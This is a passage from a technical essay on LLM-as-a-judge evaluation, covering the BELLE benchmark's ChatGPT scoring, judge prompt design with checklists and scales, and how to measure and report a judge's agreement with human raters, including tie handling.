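This calculation doesn't account for the fact that both models answered the same items, and an item that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If we also assume that the two models' item scores correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.013.

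The averaging method makes the reported gap less precise. The team averaged scores within each category and then across the eight categories other than math and code, so every category counted equally. *An Empirical Study of Instruction-tuning Large Language Models in Chinese* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later reported that the 1,000-item test had 285 open questions but only 37 extraction tasks and 40 summarization tasks. Each extraction task therefore had nearly eight times the weight of an open question. If the April test had the same make-up, the standard error of the difference is about 0.024 if the scores are independent and 0.017 if their correlation is 0.5. The reported gap is again about one standard error.

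If every item counts equally, the gap doubles to 0.037, mostly because the extended version did better on open questions (0.422 against 0.355). That gap is about 2.7 standard errors, assuming the same correlation. So the extended version may really have been better on this test, although the reported averages do not establish it. A team that chose between the two ways of averaging after seeing the scores could reach either conclusion, so it needs to choose before seeing them.

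A large difference can also be misleading. When the team added 500,000 examples from its own BELLE data, the score rose from 0.670 to 0.762. That gain is nearly four standard errors even on the least favorable of these calculations, so chance is a poor explanation. But Ji and colleagues acknowledged that some of it may have come from the new training data being similar to the test. Adding more test items of the same kind would shrink the standard error but would not fix this problem.

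### The case for using ChatGPT anyway

Using ChatGPT as the annotator could save people a lot of work for little money. Scoring four models three times on 2,210 items takes 26,520 judgments, which would have cost about $53 at OpenAI's March 2023 price if each judgment used 1,000 tokens. For the ranking study, colleagues had to make 9,000 separate rankings.

The realistic alternative to using ChatGPT was often a much smaller test or none. Ji and colleagues listed how seven open chatbot projects had evaluated their models. Dolly, Dolly 2.0 and Baize only showed sample outputs. Vicuna used GPT-4 to score answers to 80 questions. Alpaca, LLaMA-GPT4 and Koala used human raters on a few hundred items at most. Scoring a thousand items with an imperfect judge can reveal a weakness that a handful of chosen examples would not.

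A fixed set of items and prompts also lets other teams repeat a comparison if they use the same version of the judge. The Beike team recorded the dates of its ChatGPT calls, which helps because OpenAI could change the model behind the interface.

The scores were probably reliable enough to detect large differences. Sun and colleagues compared ordinary training, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added ones. With the same 2 million examples, ordinary training scored 0.710 and LoRA 0.609. That gap is between four and five standard errors if the same assumptions hold. Because both models learned from the same examples, a scoring bias toward ChatGPT's style should have helped them about equally, though a model that learned the examples more thoroughly might have picked up more of the style.

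Smaller gains are less certain. The LoRA models scored 0.589, 0.609 and 0.624 when trained on 600,000, 2 million and 4 million examples. Both increases are in the expected direction, but neither is clearly larger than chance. Sun and colleagues summarized the trend as about two points for every doubling of the data, but their own LoRA scores rose by an average of about 1.3 points per doubling.

### How others reused the BELLE test

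Scoring by a judge model has since become an ordinary commercial service. Tencent Cloud, for example, lets customers upload questions, reference answers and a model's responses for a judge model to score. Other researchers also adopted the BELLE test, and their results show how the choice of judge and test can affect conclusions about training.

Si and colleagues used the 1,000-item version, with ChatGPT as the judge, to compare Chinese language models and training sets. They were surprised that Bloomz and Bloomz-mt, which had received extra training on language tasks, scored lower (43.9 and 43.7 out of 100) than the original Bloom (48.2). They attributed this to response length, noting that ChatGPT often gave short responses lower scores. Bloom's responses averaged 481 words, compared with 83 for Bloomz and 58 for Bloomz-mt.

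In their example, the instruction is to draw conclusions from figures showing that a fund's assets grew from 1.54 billion to 2.55 billion over about three years. Bloom repeated the figures, and ChatGPT gave it 0.5, commenting that the response contained no analysis and no conclusion. Bloomz-mt correctly concluded that the assets were constantly growing, but got 0. Bloomz also got 0, but its response gave a wrong figure for the growth.

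One example cannot distinguish a bias against short responses from a fair preference for fuller ones, and the reference answer here was a long analysis. Si and colleagues also gave the models a multiple-choice exam, on which the ranking was reversed, with Bloomz getting 30.4% right and Bloom 4.0%. That result is also inconclusive, because Bloom often failed to give its answer in the required form.

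The same problem affects Si and colleagues' conclusion that training on collections of standard language tasks damages a model's ability to follow instructions. Training Bloom on one such collection, xP3, lowered its BELLE score from 48.2 to 29.4 but raised its exam score from 4.0% to 18.8%. Si and colleagues also pointed out that many xP3 tasks have very short answers, so some of the drop in the BELLE score may reflect how ChatGPT scored brevity.

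BELLE's own training set got the highest BELLE score, 59.2. Si and colleagues attribute this to its size of 1.54 million examples. But a set of 1.76 million examples from another project scored only 54.3, and Alpaca-GPT4 reached 58.1 with just 49,000. BELLE's examples had an advantage because they came from much the same process as the test. On the exam, BELLE's set did slightly worse than Alpaca-GPT4.

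This kind of ambiguity remained with a newer judge. *COIG-CQIA* (Liang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared sources of Chinese training data by having GPT-4o judge models on about 200 BELLE items. The model trained on data from Ruozhiba, an online forum known for puns and trick questions, scored highest, with 83.5 after training on only 240 examples. The next source scored 72.8. Liang and colleagues suggested that the forum's logical traps had improved the model's reasoning.

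Another possible reason is that the judge was closely related to GPT-4, which had written the Ruozhiba answers. Human evaluators identified the trick in each question and prompted GPT-4 until it answered correctly, while many of the other sources used text that people had written online. Liang and colleagues ran a human evaluation, but it compared a model trained on a mixture of sources with five other chatbots, so it did not test the Ruozhiba result.

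*Learning from "Silly" Questions Improves Large Language Models, But Only Slightly* (2024) followed up by creating training data using rules drawn from Ruozhiba. Models trained on the new data did modestly better than those trained on the starting data in subjects such as philosophical thinking and puns, but tended to do worse in science and mathematics.

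## Writing the judge's prompt

Whoever writes the judge's prompt has to decide how many responses to include at once, which criteria to set, whether to supply a reference answer and what form the verdict should take. The Beike team made these decisions for BELLE without checking any of them against human scores. Later studies have tested most of them, and some matter much more than others.

Take the instruction "Summarize this notice in three bullet points, under 40 words, without naming the company." The notice, which is invented, reads:

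> Northgate Water will shut off the supply to Mill Lane on Tuesday from 9 am to 3 pm to replace a damaged main. Residents should store drinking water beforehand. The water may look cloudy for an hour after the supply returns. Running the cold tap will clear it.

Response A is a useful summary, but it names the company:

> - Northgate Water will shut off Mill Lane's supply on Tuesday, 9 am to 3 pm.
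> - Store drinking water beforehand.
> - If water looks cloudy afterwards, run the cold tap.

Response B obeys all three restrictions, but it leaves out the hours and the advice to store water:

> Mill Lane will have no water for part of Tuesday. Workers are replacing a damaged main. Water may look cloudy for an hour afterwards.

### One response, two, or several at a time

Single-answer grading costs much less than pairwise comparison when there are many candidates. Scoring ten candidates takes ten judgments per instruction, while comparing every pair takes 10 × 9 / 2 = 45, or 90 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, paid $150 for about 24,600 scores from ChatGPT and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, each run in both orders. A developer can avoid most of the extra comparisons by comparing each candidate only with the same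 baseline model.

List ranking needs only one call per instruction, but the judge's preference between two responses can depend on the other responses in the list. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had two Llama 3 models rank three responses, then replaced one. The order of the two remaining responses reversed in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and on where the new response appeared.

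The main advantage of pairwise comparison is that it picks up small differences. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 was far better at telling responses apart when it saw them side by side. But a judge may also respond to differences that should not count. Tripathi and colleagues had four open models judge pairs of chatbot answers, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its content. This flipped about 35% of the pairwise verdicts, but only 9% of the verdicts based on single scores.

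In another of their tests, each instruction had three formatting requirements and both responses met all of them. The pairwise prompt told the judge to consider only the formatting, to ignore length and order, and to declare a tie if the responses were equally good. The judges declared a tie in only 2.4% to 7.3% of pairs. When they scored the responses separately, they gave both the same score 85% to 93% of the time.

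A judge that gives most responses the same score will rarely be swayed by style, but it may also miss real differences. In this test, single scores still worked when one response broke a requirement. Making the worse response more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of pairwise comparison, but the accuracy of single scores stayed about the same.

### When scores and comparisons contradict each other

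Bansal and colleagues checked whether scores and comparisons lead to the same verdict. ChatGPT scored responses from 1 to 7 and separately compared them in pairs, and human raters did the same for a smaller set. The researchers converted the scores into preferences, so a response scored 5 beat one scored 4, and two 5s were a tie.

| | ChatGPT (about 42,000 pairs) | People (500 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
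| Same verdict in both formats | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

The two formats disagreed on nearly 60% of pairs, mostly because one produced a tie. But even when both produced a winner, they gave opposite winners 38% of the time when ChatGPT judged and 34% when people did. All the responses came from one small model, Alpaca-7B, and responses in the contradictory pairs tended to be closer in quality, so the formats would probably conflict less on responses of very different quality.

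Differences between raters do not fully explain the human figures. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same 33 people do both scoring and pairwise comparison on the same 720 items at different times. The two methods produced the same verdict 60% of the time and opposite winners about 12% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that pairwise labels are more reliable, although many developers prefer them because they expect them to be. Different raters agreed on 59% of items when comparing and 54% when scoring, with nearly equal kappas of 0.40 and 0.38.

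The format can also change which training method appears to work better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ChatGPT's scores and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B. They measured how much this raised Alpaca's win rate against text-davinci-003. When people compared the responses, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 points with the model trained on comparisons and 5 with the one trained on scores.

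A team choosing between two versions of a model has good reason to use pairwise comparison, as long as it checks for the effects of style. Single-answer grading is safer for checking whether summaries follow instructions. The human labels used to test the judge should be in the same format as the judge's verdicts, or some of the disagreement will come from the difference in format.

### Naming the criteria

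The simplest prompt for the summary task would look like this:

```
Score the response to the instruction from 1 to 5, where 5 is best.
Reply with the number only.

Instruction: Summarize this notice in three bullet points, under 40 words,
without naming the company.
Notice: (text of the notice)
Response: (text of the response)
```

Both summaries could easily get a 4. Each is clear, short and faithful to the notice, and the prompt doesn't specify whether naming the company is a small slip or a complete failure. Describing what each score means helps only a little. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines a 4 as mostly accurate and comprehensive, perhaps with slight errors or minor omissions, and a 3 as lacking critical details or containing inaccuracies. A judge could defend either score for either summary, and the developer couldn't tell from the score alone what to fix.

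Judges are especially likely to overlook omissions like those in Response B if the prompt does not mention completeness. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) had several Claude models pass or fail a set of reports. With no listed criteria, every model passed all the correct reports, but also 75% to 100% of the reports that left out a finding. Six handwritten checks caught every flaw and still passed about 96% of the correct reports. The results were almost the same whether the checks were a yes/no list, a paragraph or items scored from 1 to 5.

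A judge may not stick to the criterion named in its prompt. Tripathi and colleagues clearly told their judges to consider only formatting, but the judges still favored an assertive tone. Naming a criterion does at least give the judge and the human raters the same question to answer.

### Adding a reference answer

A reference answer is most useful when there is one right result, as in math. But many summaries of the water notice would be acceptable, and a judge given only one of them may mark down a response for choosing other details or words. In Wang and colleagues' early test, adding a reference story to a prompt for judging stories lowered ChatGPT's agreement with people.

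For open-ended tasks, a list of facts that any good response must contain is often better than a reference answer. If the task is to summarize a notice about a shut-off, for example, the judge can check that the summary gives the hours without comparing it with someone else's summary. The judge also needs the notice to check whether the hours are right.

### Choosing the scale

The range of the scale has a modest effect on how closely a judge's scores match people's. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured agreement by intraclass correlation, which falls when two sets of scores differ in level or in order. The models' average scores agreed most closely with the students' scores on the 0–5 scale (0.853), followed by 0–100 (0.840) and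 0–10 (0.805).

These differences are too small to show which scale is best, especially since each of the six data sets contributed only 25 items. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chatbot questions, the 0–10 scale did best, at 0.570 against 0.517 for 0–5 and 0.470 for 0–100. The human scores may also explain part of the overall result, because people agreed with each other slightly less on the 0–10 scale, while the models agreed slightly more. The study let all raters give fractional scores, so it compared the ranges of the scales rather than how many steps they had.

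Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality like Humans*, compared scales with two, three and seven levels and found that ChatGPT matched people better on the coarser scales. However, some agreement on a two-level scale is due to chance, and a coarse scale produces more ties between responses. A five- or six-point scale with a description of each level is a reasonable default, though the evidence for it is not strong.

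Changing the scale halfway through a project is riskier than starting with a slightly worse one, because a 4 out of 5 on an open-ended question is not equivalent to an 8 out of 10. Li and colleagues found that agreement between the same judge's scores on the three scales averaged only 0.74 for MT-Bench, even after they converted the scores to a common range. On a data set about toxic language, agreement was about 0.95.

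### Reasons, ties, output and model version

A prompt that asks for reasons should ask for them before the score. Language models write their output in order, so a reason written after the score can't have influenced it.

A pairwise prompt should normally allow ties, since human raters often have no preference. Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters expressed none in 20% of their judgments, and without a tie option the judge has to pick a winner even then. But the option only helps if the judge uses it, and Tripathi and colleagues' judges mostly didn't. A few pairs of equally good responses that differ in style will show whether the judge does. Identical responses are too easy a test, because Zheng and colleagues' judges always called those ties.

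A program also has to be able to read the judge's output. In a 2023 test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave its verdict in the wrong format 2.5% to 3.8% of the time, while GPT-4 made no such errors. Many current interfaces can restrict the output to certain values, such as a whole number from 1 to 5. This prevents unreadable verdicts but forces the judge to give a score even when it has no good basis for one. If the program discards unreadable verdicts, the researcher should report how many there were, because they may be more common for certain kinds of response.

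Finally, the researcher should name the exact version of the judge, as Qin and colleagues did with gpt-4-0314. Zheng and colleagues warned that single scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. If a version is withdrawn, the researcher can have the new judge score a sample of old responses to check whether a change in scores comes from the candidates or the judge. Specific criteria reduce the differences between judges. With the six handwritten checks in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, every judge passed between 95.8% and 100% of the correct reports.

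### Splitting an instruction into yes/no checks

Checklist grading replaces the overall score with a separate yes-or-no question for each requirement. Qin and colleagues wrote 2,250 such questions for 500 instructions. For example, one instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative. Its questions include whether there are exactly ten reviews and whether each is one sentence long. If even one review has two sentences, the answer to the length question is "no". A model's score is the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of questions.

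People agree more when they use checklists. Three experts judged five models' responses to 50 of the instructions, first with scores from 1 to 5 and then with the checklist questions. Qin and colleagues converted both into verdicts on which of two models had done better. The experts' agreement beyond chance, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.28 with scores and 0.53 with checklists. The experts always used the checklist second, when they already knew the responses, so familiarity may account for some of the gain.

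GPT-4 gave the same answer as the majority of experts on 89% of the questions, compared with 84% for crowd workers. It cost $19.40, while the crowd workers cost $187.50 and the experts about $1,416. But a judge that is right on 89% of questions, with independent errors, gets every answer right on a six-item checklist only about half the time (0.89⁶ ≈ 0.50). When Qin and colleagues used GPT-4's answers to decide which of two responses was better or whether they were tied, its verdicts matched the experts' on 59% of pairs. It picked the opposite winner on only 3%, compared with 13.7% for the crowd workers.

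*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, also supports separate checks. Language models ranked responses better by judging each requirement than by comparing whole responses. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, reached a Kendall correlation of 0.609 with the correct order, compared with 0.755 for people. (Kendall correlation is similar to Spearman, but depends on how many pairs are in the right order.) The judges' main weakness was missing violations.

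For the water notice, a program can count the bullet points and words. *Video-IFBench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about videos, divides the work in this way, with a program checking length, format and keywords and a judge handling the rest. A program could also search for "Northgate", but it might miss an abbreviation or a misspelling, so this check goes to the judge:

```
Answer four questions about the response. For each one, first give a
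one-sentence reason, then answer yes or no. Answer yes only if the response
fully meets the requirement. Ignore anything the questions do not cover.

1. Does the response avoid identifying the company?
2. Does it give the day and hours of the shut-off?
3. Does it tell residents to store drinking water beforehand?
4. Does the notice support everything in the response?

After your reasons, write one last line in this form:
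1=yes; 2=no; 3=yes; 4=yes

Instruction: (text of the instruction)
Notice: (text of the notice)
Response: (text of the response)
```

The demand for full compliance follows *IF-CRITIC* (2025), whose guideline for human annotators counts any omission or error as "Not Followed". The questions should also not overlap. *DIALEVAL* (2026) requires each item to be indivisible and none to imply another, because otherwise one mistake costs a response several points. Correct answers would give this result:

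| Check | Done by | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bullet points | Program | Yes | Yes |
| Under 40 words | Program | Yes (28) | Yes (24) |
| Company not identified | Judge | **No** | Yes |
| Day and hours | Judge | Yes | **No** |
| Advice to store water | Judge | Yes | **No** |
| Supported by the notice | Judge | Yes | Yes |
| Requirements met | | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The table shows what is wrong with each summary, which a score of 4 for each would not. But the ranking depends on which checks are included. With only the three restrictions stated in the instruction, Response B would win 3 to 2. Adding the content checks puts Response A ahead, although its one error might make it unusable to a client who insisted on anonymity.

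Counting "yes" answers gives every requirement equal weight, though requirements are rarely equally important. *Video-IFBench* also reports how often a response meets every requirement, and by that measure both summaries fail. Wen and colleagues counted one response as better only if it met every requirement the other met and at least one more. Under their rule, neither summary beats the other. A team should choose its rule before seeing the results, and it may want to make some requirements compulsory.

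### Where checklists fall short

Writing a checklist for every instruction takes time, so many researchers have a model do it. *RubricBench* (2026) reproduces a prompt that has the model break the instruction into testable parts and sort them into four levels. Such checklists can be far too strict. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, judges using a generated checklist passed at most 4.2% of correct reports. Researchers should therefore try a new checklist on a few responses known to be good.

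In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested eight judges with checklists generated in six ways. The judges answered the checklist items and then gave an overall verdict. On 885 pairs of responses, six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist. The researchers also tried using a checklist only when a judge's repeated verdicts disagreed, which significantly improved results in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and method. The same approach gave no significant improvement when judges scored single responses from 1 to 5.

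The human scores may partly explain that last result. The experts who gave them agreed only weakly to moderately, with correlations of 0.353 on the easier instructions and 0.519 on the harder ones, which limited how well any judge could match them. Furuhashi and colleagues also found that many of the items that reduced agreement with people closely resembled items people had written. Raters giving an overall score may not be weighing the requirements they would list if asked.

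Separate checks can also distract a judge from what is missing overall. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which, on tasks that demanded completeness, judges that considered the whole response using detailed criteria did better than judges that checked one point at a time. The list for the water notice explicitly checks for the two facts residents most need, but it would not catch the omission of a third that whoever wrote it had forgotten.

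Judges that agree more with each other do not necessarily agree more with people. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test built on unsolved biomedical questions, replaced general scores with a fixed checklist for each question. This raised the correlation between judges from 0.35 to 0.82, but the paper did not compare the judges with human experts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a method that finds and rewrites the criteria on which five judges disagreed, without human labels. Afterwards, the judges agreed more with each other but no more with people than before.

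### Fitting the judge to a particular group of raters

Raters often follow conventions missing from the written criteria. Someone grading English learners' essays, for example, may compare each one with other learners' essays, while a judge takes the description of a top score literally. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that judges came closest to raters when the criteria referred to something visible in the text. Where a score seemed to depend on the raters' background knowledge or habits, all the language-model judges erred in the same direction.

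The easiest remedy is to show the judge some responses that the raters have already scored. Huang and colleagues found that ChatGPT matched people better when the prompt included examples similar to the item it was judging. Examples make the prompt longer and may introduce their own biases. When Zheng and colleagues added three sample judgments to GPT-4's prompt, it gave the same verdict after the answers were reordered 77.5% of the time, up from 65.0%, but each call cost four times as much. They cautioned that the more consistent verdicts might not be more accurate.

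With thousands of human scores, a team can train the judge itself. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) used soft prompt tuning on four small open models. A normal prompt reaches the model as a series of vectors, one for each token. Soft prompt tuning adds vectors at the front, 32 in this case, and adjusts them until the model's scores match the human ones. The model does not change, so a team can store a separate set of vectors for each criterion or group of raters.

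The training data were 9,615 responses from shopping chatbots, which three people had scored from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. Janusko and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance level and negative for systematic disagreement. Tuning improved all four models on all three criteria. The smallest model's alpha for bias rose from −0.76 to 0.75. After tuning, Qwen 3.5 9B, which has 9 billion parameters, matched the raters better on every criterion than two of OpenAI's GPT-5 models did.

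However, the starting point was unusually bad. On toxicity, where 5 meant harmless, one Llama model had partly reversed the scale, and flipping its scores raised its alpha from −0.54 to 0.39. The GPT-5 models also got only a short version of the criteria. When Janusko and colleagues gave the untuned models the full guideline written for the raters, Qwen 3.5 9B's alpha for toxicity rose from −0.40 to 0.76. The guideline had mixed effects on alpha for bias and personalization.

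A team should therefore try the raters' own guideline before it collects thousands of scores for training. If it does train a judge, it needs to test the judge on responses that were not used in training. Janusko and colleagues did this, but for each model and criterion they reported whichever of two training variants scored better on the test, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. Their judges also learned to predict the average of three raters, so they will reproduce any mistakes those raters shared.

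## Measuring how often the judge agrees with people

However carefully someone writes the judge's prompt, only a comparison with human verdicts can show whether it works. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Sample instructions that users really send, and collect responses from the kinds of candidates the judge will have to compare.
2. Have at least two people, and preferably more, evaluate each item without seeing the models' names or anyone else's verdict.
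3. Calculate how often the people agree with each other.
4. Run the judge on the same items and calculate how often it agrees with the people.

### Collecting the human verdicts

*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) compared six people with six judges on 20 prompts, each answered by six models. Instead of using all 15 possible pairs of responses per prompt, the researchers arranged the six responses in a circle and paired each one with its two neighbors, which gave 6 pairs per prompt and 120 in total. The people and the judges evaluated the same pairs without knowing which models had written the responses, and each person saw the responses in a different order.

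One person agreed with the other five less than those five agreed with each other (0.49 against 0.56), so the researchers left that person out. Removing an outlier raises human-human agreement and changes whose taste the judge has to match, so a team should set its rule for exclusions before it sees the verdicts. A sample of 120 pairs is also small. If the judge agrees with people on 65% of pairs, the margin of error is between 8 and 9 percentage points with 120 pairs and about 4 with 500.

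Measured agreement also depends on who the raters are. For *AlpacaFarm*, 34 crowd workers took a 25-question test, and the researchers kept the 16 who agreed with them more than 70% of the time. This probably selected for careful raters, but it also favored people who shared the researchers' taste. Having these raters evaluate one model on 805 instructions cost $242.

If users' instructions are private, a public set may be a reasonable substitute. AlpacaFarm compared its 805 instructions, which came from public data sets, with 200 real ones from a chatbot demo. The judge's win rates for 11 systems were closely correlated across the two sets (r² = 0.97), although the demo instructions were fairly simple.

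Raters may also agree more if they think about separate qualities first. In *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024), three people ranked the texts in 200 pairs of creative writing. For half of the pairs, they first scored five qualities, such as readability and logic, and they agreed more often on which text in those pairs was better overall.

### The study behind the 80% figure

The most cited evidence that a judge can match human raters comes from Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that included writing, math and coding. Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, then cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers.

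GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, with their order swapped the second time, and the researchers recorded a tie if the two verdicts conflicted. They defined agreement as the chance that the judge and a randomly chosen rater, or two randomly chosen raters, give the same verdict on a random question.

| | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a rater, first question | 66% | 85% |
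| Two raters, first question | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a rater, follow-up | 66% | 85% |
| Two raters, follow-up | 67% | 82% |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, the same level as people reached with each other, which is a fair summary of the right-hand column. The results do not show that GPT-4 did better than people. Its lead of 4 percentage points on the first question has a standard error of about 2.2 points, even if every vote is treated as independent. The votes were not fully independent, because each rater judged many pairs. With ties included, GPT-4 was slightly behind on the follow-up questions.

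Single-answer grading looked just as good with ties excluded, with 85% agreement on the first question. With ties included, agreement fell to 60%, lower than between two human raters, because GPT-4 often gave both answers the same score.

When raters disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. The raters considered it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed things the raters had missed, but people may also find a fluent explanation persuasive even when it is wrong.

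Zheng and colleagues repeated the test with about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the users 87% of the time, and GPT-3.5, the version of ChatGPT used in the early studies, agreed 83% of the time. These figures make GPT-3.5, the cheaper model, look closer to GPT-4 than it was, because its 83% comes from only 1,567 of 3,061 votes, about half. With ties included, GPT-3.5 agreed with users 54% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-4.

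### What excluding ties removes

The published percentages and vote counts are enough to work out roughly what happened to the missing votes. On the first MT-Bench question, GPT-4 matched a rater on 66% of 1,343 votes, or 886. On the 859 votes where both picked a winner, they matched 85% of the time, or 730 times. The other 156 matches must be pairs that both called a tie. The same calculation for the other comparisons gives this table:

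| | GPT-4 and a rater, MT-Bench | Two raters, MT-Bench | GPT-4 and a user, Arena | GPT-3.5 and a user, Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 54% | 54% | 55% | 42% |
| Both a tie | 12% | 9% | 9% | 12% |
| One tie, one winner | 24% | 24% | 28% | 37% |
| Opposite winners | 10% | 13% | 8% | 9% |

Excluding ties removes the two middle rows. In the first column, the verdicts in those rows match only about a third of the time, so removing them raises the agreement rate. The agreement rate for random verdicts also rises, from 33% with three options to 50% with two.

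GPT-3.5 rarely picked the response that the user had rejected. Its main weakness was that it often failed to pick a winner. The users were the same in both Arena columns, so the larger share of mismatches between a tie and a winner comes from GPT-3.5. Many of its ties were cases where its verdict changed with the order of the answers.

People declare ties more often when two models are closely matched. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that users declared a tie in 11.4% of votes for the median pair of Chatbot Arena models. The median was 21.1% for pairs that won about equally often against each other. Excluding ties therefore removes many close comparisons, which are often the ones a developer cares about.

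Reporting is more informative when it includes the agreement rate with ties, the rate without ties and the number of votes behind it, and how often the judge and raters pick opposite winners. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) reports similar figures for 150 pairs of AI-generated research ideas. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same verdict as people 63.7% of the time and picked the opposite winner 10.0% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 65.0% and 7.3%. Two people gave the same verdict only 44.0% of the time, with a confidence interval from 30% to 58%, but they also picked opposite winners just 10.0% of the time. In most disagreements, one side picked a winner and the other called a tie.

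In the test with 120 pairs, *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* reports the same pattern among people. In 63% of the disagreements between two raters, one of them had called a tie. On pairs where both picked a side, their average kappa was 0.68.

### Judges that rarely declare a tie

Some newer judges declare too few ties, the opposite problem from GPT-3.5. Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, had GPT-4.1 judge 5,103 pairs of answers from chatbots that can search the web. Users had called 20.5% of the pairs equally good and 11.4% equally bad, but GPT-4.1 declared a tie in only 4.25%.

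Users picked a winner in the other 3,475 pairs. GPT-4.1 chose the same winner in 2,298 of them and the opposite one in 1,102, so it agreed with users 68% of the time, excluding ties. Including ties, it agreed with them between 45% and 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 declared about 217 ties, 75 of them on pairs where the user had a preference, so it could have matched at most 142 of the users' 1,628 ties.

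The prompt may have been partly responsible, because it included an instruction for GPT-4.1 to declare a tie if both responses cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information. Two responses can be equally good or equally useless without meeting those conditions.

Tie rates also depend on the task. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges compared passages that a search engine might return and declared ties in about 24% to 45% of cases, more often when the passages were closer in relevance. When they picked a winner, they were usually right. Excluding ties would have hidden the judges' main failure, overlooking real differences.

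A judge that rarely declares a tie may still choose accurately. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 gave equal scores to both responses in 3,662 pairs when it saw them one at a time, although the reference labels favored one of them. When it compared those responses directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right on 78.5% of the pairs. Comparing the judge's tie rate with the raters' on the same items quickly shows whether the prompt needs a clearer definition of a tie.

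### Why easy pairs raise agreement

In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with people more often when the models it was comparing had a larger gap in win rate. With ties excluded, agreement ranged from 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for models with very different win rates.

Part of this increase comes from chance agreement, which rises when one model usually wins. If people and the judge each independently picked the stronger model 95% of the time, they would agree on 90.5% of pairs, compared with 50% for two equally good models.

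The six MT-Bench models differed widely in quality. LLaMA-13B, which was not trained to follow instructions, appears in 5 of the 15 possible pairings. An agreement rate of 85% on those models is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 would have compared two versions of Vicuna. A useful test includes pairs as close in quality as the ones the judge will have to decide, and reports agreement on those pairs separately.

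Current judges often agree with people less than GPT-4 did in 2023, and one likely reason is that the candidates they compare are closer in quality. The chatbots that GPT-4.1 compared, for example, were all commercial products of roughly the same generation. The task also matters. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges choose between two versions of a response containing advertising, or call a tie. The best judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, matched the human labels only about half the time. Combining the eight judges did not beat a small model trained on human preferences, since several of them tended to give the same verdicts.

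### Agreement on single items and on rankings

A judge can often disagree with people on single items and still rank the models correctly. Suppose three candidates answer 1,000 prompts each, and people compare each response with one from the same baseline model. The judge gives the same verdicts as people, except that it reverses 40% of them at random. On average, the results would look like this:

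| Candidate | Wins according to people | Wins according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| X | 700 | 540 |
| Y | 600 | 520 |
| Z | 500 | 500 |

People gave candidate X 700 wins and 300 losses. The judge agrees on 420 of the wins and counts 120 of the losses as wins. It agrees with people on only 60% of items, not much better than a coin toss, but it ranks the candidates in the same order as people do.

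The judge's errors shrink the measured gaps between the candidates to a fifth of their real size, which makes them harder to distinguish from noise. The judge would put Y ahead of X in nearly one run out of five with 1,000 prompts, but almost never with 10,000.

A judge could agree with people on everything except 150 of Y's losses, which it counts as wins because of a bias toward Y's style. It would agree with people on 95% of all items but give Y 750 wins and rank it above X. Adding more prompts would not fix the ranking, because these errors all favor Y.

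*AlpacaFarm* shows that a judge can have mediocre agreement with people on individual items and still rank systems almost as people do. Its judge was a pool of 13 combinations of prompts and OpenAI models. It agreed with the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another human rater. Yet the ranking of systems by simulated win rate had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking.

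The published win rates show how few mistakes lie behind that number. Of the ten systems with both a simulated and a human win rate, two neighboring pairs changed places:

1 − (6 × 4) / (10 × 99) = 0.976

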